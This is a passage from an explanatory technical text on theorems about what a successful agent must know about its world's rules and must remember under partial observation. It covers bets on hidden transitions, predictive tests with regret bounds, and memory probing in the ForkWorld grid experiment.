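All these results concern the rules. The agent can see the current state, so its success can't show whether it would remember that state. The rules may not be stored in a changing memory, since a designer can build them into the policy π, which selects actions. Richens and colleagues also note that they haven't shown the agent uses the rules to plan.

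### Good bets without knowing where one is

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that randomise and to worlds that the agent can't fully see.

Suppose the better prediction comes true with probability F. An agent that chooses it no more than half the time succeeds with probability ½ at most, which is good enough only if ½ is at least (1 − δ)F. The agent must therefore favour the better prediction whenever F is greater than 1 / (2(1 − δ)). If δ is 0.2, this threshold is 0.625, and only the row for r = 2 in the table above falls below it, so the examiner can't tell whether the true switch is at r = 2 or r = 3. If δ is ½ or more, the agent can do well enough by tossing a fair coin for every bet, so its choices reveal nothing.

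The chances in the table are still the best possible under partial observation. An agent that can't tell where it is may be unable to return to s on purpose, but if it keeps choosing actions at random, it will eventually take action a in s as many times as the goal requires. The goal has no deadline and no penalty for detours, and each attempt leads to s′ with probability p whether or not the agent notices. A competent agent must therefore still make the right prediction at the start.

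The theorem applies even when all states look the same. In the two-state example, an agent that knows only that the value flips with probability 0.2 can bet on how many of ten visits to state 0 will end in a flip. It can bet as well as possible without a sensor or any memory of past readings. Its success shows that it knows how the state changes, but it may have no information about the current state.

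Cifuentes acknowledges that the result is counterintuitive and gives three reasons for caution. First, the goals refer to hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has, and someone else must judge whether it succeeded. Second, acting at random is good enough only because the agent isn't penalized for being slow, and the theorem might fail if it were. Third, an agent that is competent only at goals about its observations need not know the hidden rules. If every state looks the same, the rules make no difference to such goals, so nothing about the rules can be inferred from the agent's success.

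Cifuentes also found simpler bets that work when the agent can see the world state. The agent chooses between betting that it will land in s′ on a single visit and betting that it will miss s′ on k visits in a row. If the probability p of landing in s′ is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers to bet on three misses in a row (probability 0.34) over one landing, but prefers one landing over four misses in a row (0.24). These two choices alone show that p is between 0.28 and 0.32.

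### Bets on what the agent will observe

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, used goals that refer only to observations, a case that Cifuentes left open. A *predictive test* consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible results, such as "take two steps forward and see a wall". The test succeeds if the agent takes those actions and observes one of those results. The probability that test T succeeds after history h is p_T(h).

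A *predictive state representation* describes an agent's situation with a list of these probabilities instead of probabilities of hidden states. In the two-state example, one test is enough, because the probability that the next reading will be 1 determines the belief. After a single reading of 1, this probability is 0.608.

Nayebi has the agent bet on whether a test will succeed. Let the *margin*, m, be the distance between the test's probability and ½. The right bet then wins with probability ½ + m and the wrong one with probability ½ − m. The *regret* is the share of the best possible success rate that the agent loses. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, then:

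```
success rate  =  ½ + m − 2mw

regret        =  2mw / (½ + m)  =  4mw / (1 + 2m)

so        w   =  regret × (1 + 2m) / 4m
```

With a margin of 0.25 and a regret of 0.05, w is 0.05 × 1.5 / 1, or 7.5 percent. With a margin of 0.05, the same regret allows 27.5 percent wrong bets, because a wrong bet adds little regret when the outcome is close to 50-50.

Nayebi's theorems assume only a limit on the agent's average regret, so the agent may do badly on some tests. Suppose the average regret is 0.05 and half of all tests have a margin of at least 0.25. If all the regret comes from those tests, the agent can make the wrong bet on them up to 15 percent of the time. An agent that does better than this must be able to tell which results are likely. However, if the same answer is nearly always right, an agent that always gives it does well without predicting anything. Nayebi therefore requires a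 mix of tests likely to succeed and tests likely to fail.

A perfect agent bets on success whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.9, so a simple bet doesn't reveal the exact probability. To find it, the examiner can offer a choice between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the examiner uses ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. In the two-state example, after one reading of 1, the chance that the next reading will be 1 is 0.608, so a perfect agent prefers betting on 1 to entering any of the six lotteries with lower chances. The examiner therefore estimates the probability as 6/10.

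Nayebi proved that with K lotteries, the average squared error of such estimates is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, this implies a typical error of at most 0.05 for a perfect agent, 0.07 for one with a regret of 0.001, and 0.32 for one with a regret of 0.05, so the bound is useful only when regret is very low. Under further assumptions, including that the predictions change linearly with each new action and observation, the examiner can also recover how the agent should update those predictions.

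### Why both theorems can be true

Nayebi writes that an agent's success under partial observation doesn't generally reveal the hidden transition probabilities, while Cifuentes proves that these probabilities can be recovered. The two results are compatible because they concern agents that succeed at different goals.

Suppose a hidden value flips with probability 0.2 in one world and 0.4 in another, and the agent's screen is always blank in both. Every test about the screen has the same result in both worlds, so an agent can be perfect at Nayebi's bets without knowing the flip probability. But the probability that at most three of ten visits to state 0 will end in a flip is 0.88 in the first world and 0.38 in the second. An agent that is competent in Cifuentes's sense therefore has to bet differently on that outcome in each world.

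No agent could learn the difference by watching the blank screen. An agent that bets correctly must have gotten the information some other way, such as from a designer who knew the flip probability or through training by someone who could see the hidden value and scored the agent's bets. Cifuentes's theorem shows what follows if an agent succeeds at such goals, but not that an agent could learn to succeed from its own observations.

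### When two histories must leave different memories

Nayebi also has a theorem about what the agent must remember. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but a test succeeds with probability 0.75 after one and 0.25 after the other. If both histories leave the agent in the same memory state, it has to bet the same way after both, or randomise with the same probabilities. It then wins half its bets on average, when it could have won three quarters, so its regret is at least one third. If such cases make up a tenth of the evaluation, they add at least 0.033 to the average regret. An agent with lower average regret must have distinguished at least some of these histories in its memory.

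In Cifuentes's three-state example, the test "choose b and see o2" always succeeds in one of the two states that look alike and always fails in the other. An agent that can't tell those states apart loses half the bets it could have won.

In the two-state example, by contrast, an agent that bets at even odds on the next reading doesn't need to remember anything before the latest one. If the latest reading is 1, the next is more likely to be 1 than 0, whatever came before. But the probability is 0.65 after a long run of 1s and only 0.52 if the 1 follows a long run of 0s. If the agent can instead choose a lottery with a 0.6 chance of winning, it should bet on 1 after the run of 1s but enter the lottery when the 1 follows a run of 0s, so it has to remember more than the latest reading. What an agent's success shows about its memory therefore depends on the choices it has to make.

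### The same fork with different controls

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) applied a similar argument to actions instead of bets. In their setting, the agent sees its position but not which of several environments it is in. The environment stays the same for a whole episode, so it is both a rule of the world for that episode and a hidden part of W. Suppose two environments look the same at some point, but every action that is good there in one is bad in the other. An agent that does well in both must have a different memory in each when it reaches that point.

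Suppose a near-optimal agent reaches the point at step 10 with probability 0.9. A wrong action there costs at least 1 point, and each step multiplies the value of later payoffs by 0.99. If the agent's total is within 0.05 points of the best possible in each environment, it can't choose wrongly very often:

```
chance of a wrong action   ≤  0.05 / (0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ × 1)  =  0.061

difference in memory       ≥  1 − 0.061 − 0.061          =  0.88
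```

The difference is the *total variation distance*, which is 0 if the memory states have the same probabilities in both environments and 1 if no memory state occurs in both. If the distance is 0.88 and the two environments are equally likely, someone who sees only the agent's memory can name the environment correctly 94 percent of the time.

Yamin and colleagues illustrated this with ForkWorld, a grid in which a corridor forks into one arm going up and one going down. The agent knows which end to reach, but in one of the two environments the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. A memoryless agent with a fixed rule can succeed in at most half the cases, because it presses the same button every time it is at the fork.

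| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 |
| Remembers its last few steps | 0.88 |
| Recurrent network that sees positions | 0.75 |
| Recurrent network that sees positions and its own past actions | 0.78 |
| No memory, but knows which environment it is in | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network that knows which environment it is in | 0.78 |

The memoryless agent succeeded less than half the time, often because it hesitated at the fork until time ran out. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training signals. The last row suggests that the recurrent networks had trouble with training too, since their success rate didn't exceed 0.78 even when they knew the environment.

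The researchers then tried to identify the environment from each agent's internal activity. On the first visit to the fork, they did no better than chance for any agent, because nothing in the corridor shows whether the controls are swapped. On later visits, after the agent had tried a button and come back, they were right 97 to 100 percent of the time for the three agents that had to rely on memory. For the memoryless agent, they still did no better than chance.

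This fits the reasoning behind the theorem but doesn't test its bound. The theorem compares the agent with one that acts as if it knew the environment from the start. Such an agent never has to return to the fork, so the bound applies only to the first visit, when no memory could contain the answer. In ForkWorld, an agent can recover from a wrong turn in a few steps. If a wrong turn ended the episode, no agent could do well in both environments without being told which one it was in, however good its memory.

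Yamin and colleagues also proved that if the value of certain goals about the next step can be estimated from a memory, that memory contains enough information to approximately reconstruct the local rules. The value of such a goal is an average over the possible next states, which helps explain the result. In ForkWorld, they trained a program to predict the agent's next position at the fork from its internal activity and its action. For the recurrent network that saw only positions, the program was wrong 17 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for always guessing the most common next position. For the memoryless agent, the program did no better than guessing this way.

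### Distinctions that success does not require

An agent's success shows that it remembers a difference between two histories only if the histories call for different choices and the current observation doesn't already distinguish them. The agent must also face the choice often enough, and lose enough by choosing wrongly, for the mistakes to show in its results. Nayebi proved that two agents' memories must match, apart from how they label their memory states, if both agents have almost no regret on the same tests and neither keeps any distinction that those tests don't require. Most agents also remember things they don't need, and we can't tell from their success what these are.

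An agent can also be wrong about rare events without performing worse. If a transition has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a perfect agent betting on how often it occurs in 100 visits always predicts "at most r" times, even when r is 0. It would make the same predictions if the probability were 1 in 150. Only longer goals can show whether the agent distinguishes the two probabilities.

Even an agent that knows every transition probability may not know what would have happened if it had acted differently. Nayebi compares two worlds, each with a hidden coin toss at every step. In the first, the coin alone decides whether the next state is 0 or 1. In the second, the next state matches the coin if the agent chooses action 0 and is the opposite if it chooses action 1. In both worlds, each action leads to each state half the time, so the agent cannot tell them apart from any record of actions and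 results. Suppose the agent chooses action 0 and the next state is 1. If it had chosen action 1 instead, the state would still have been 1 in the first world, but 0 in the second.
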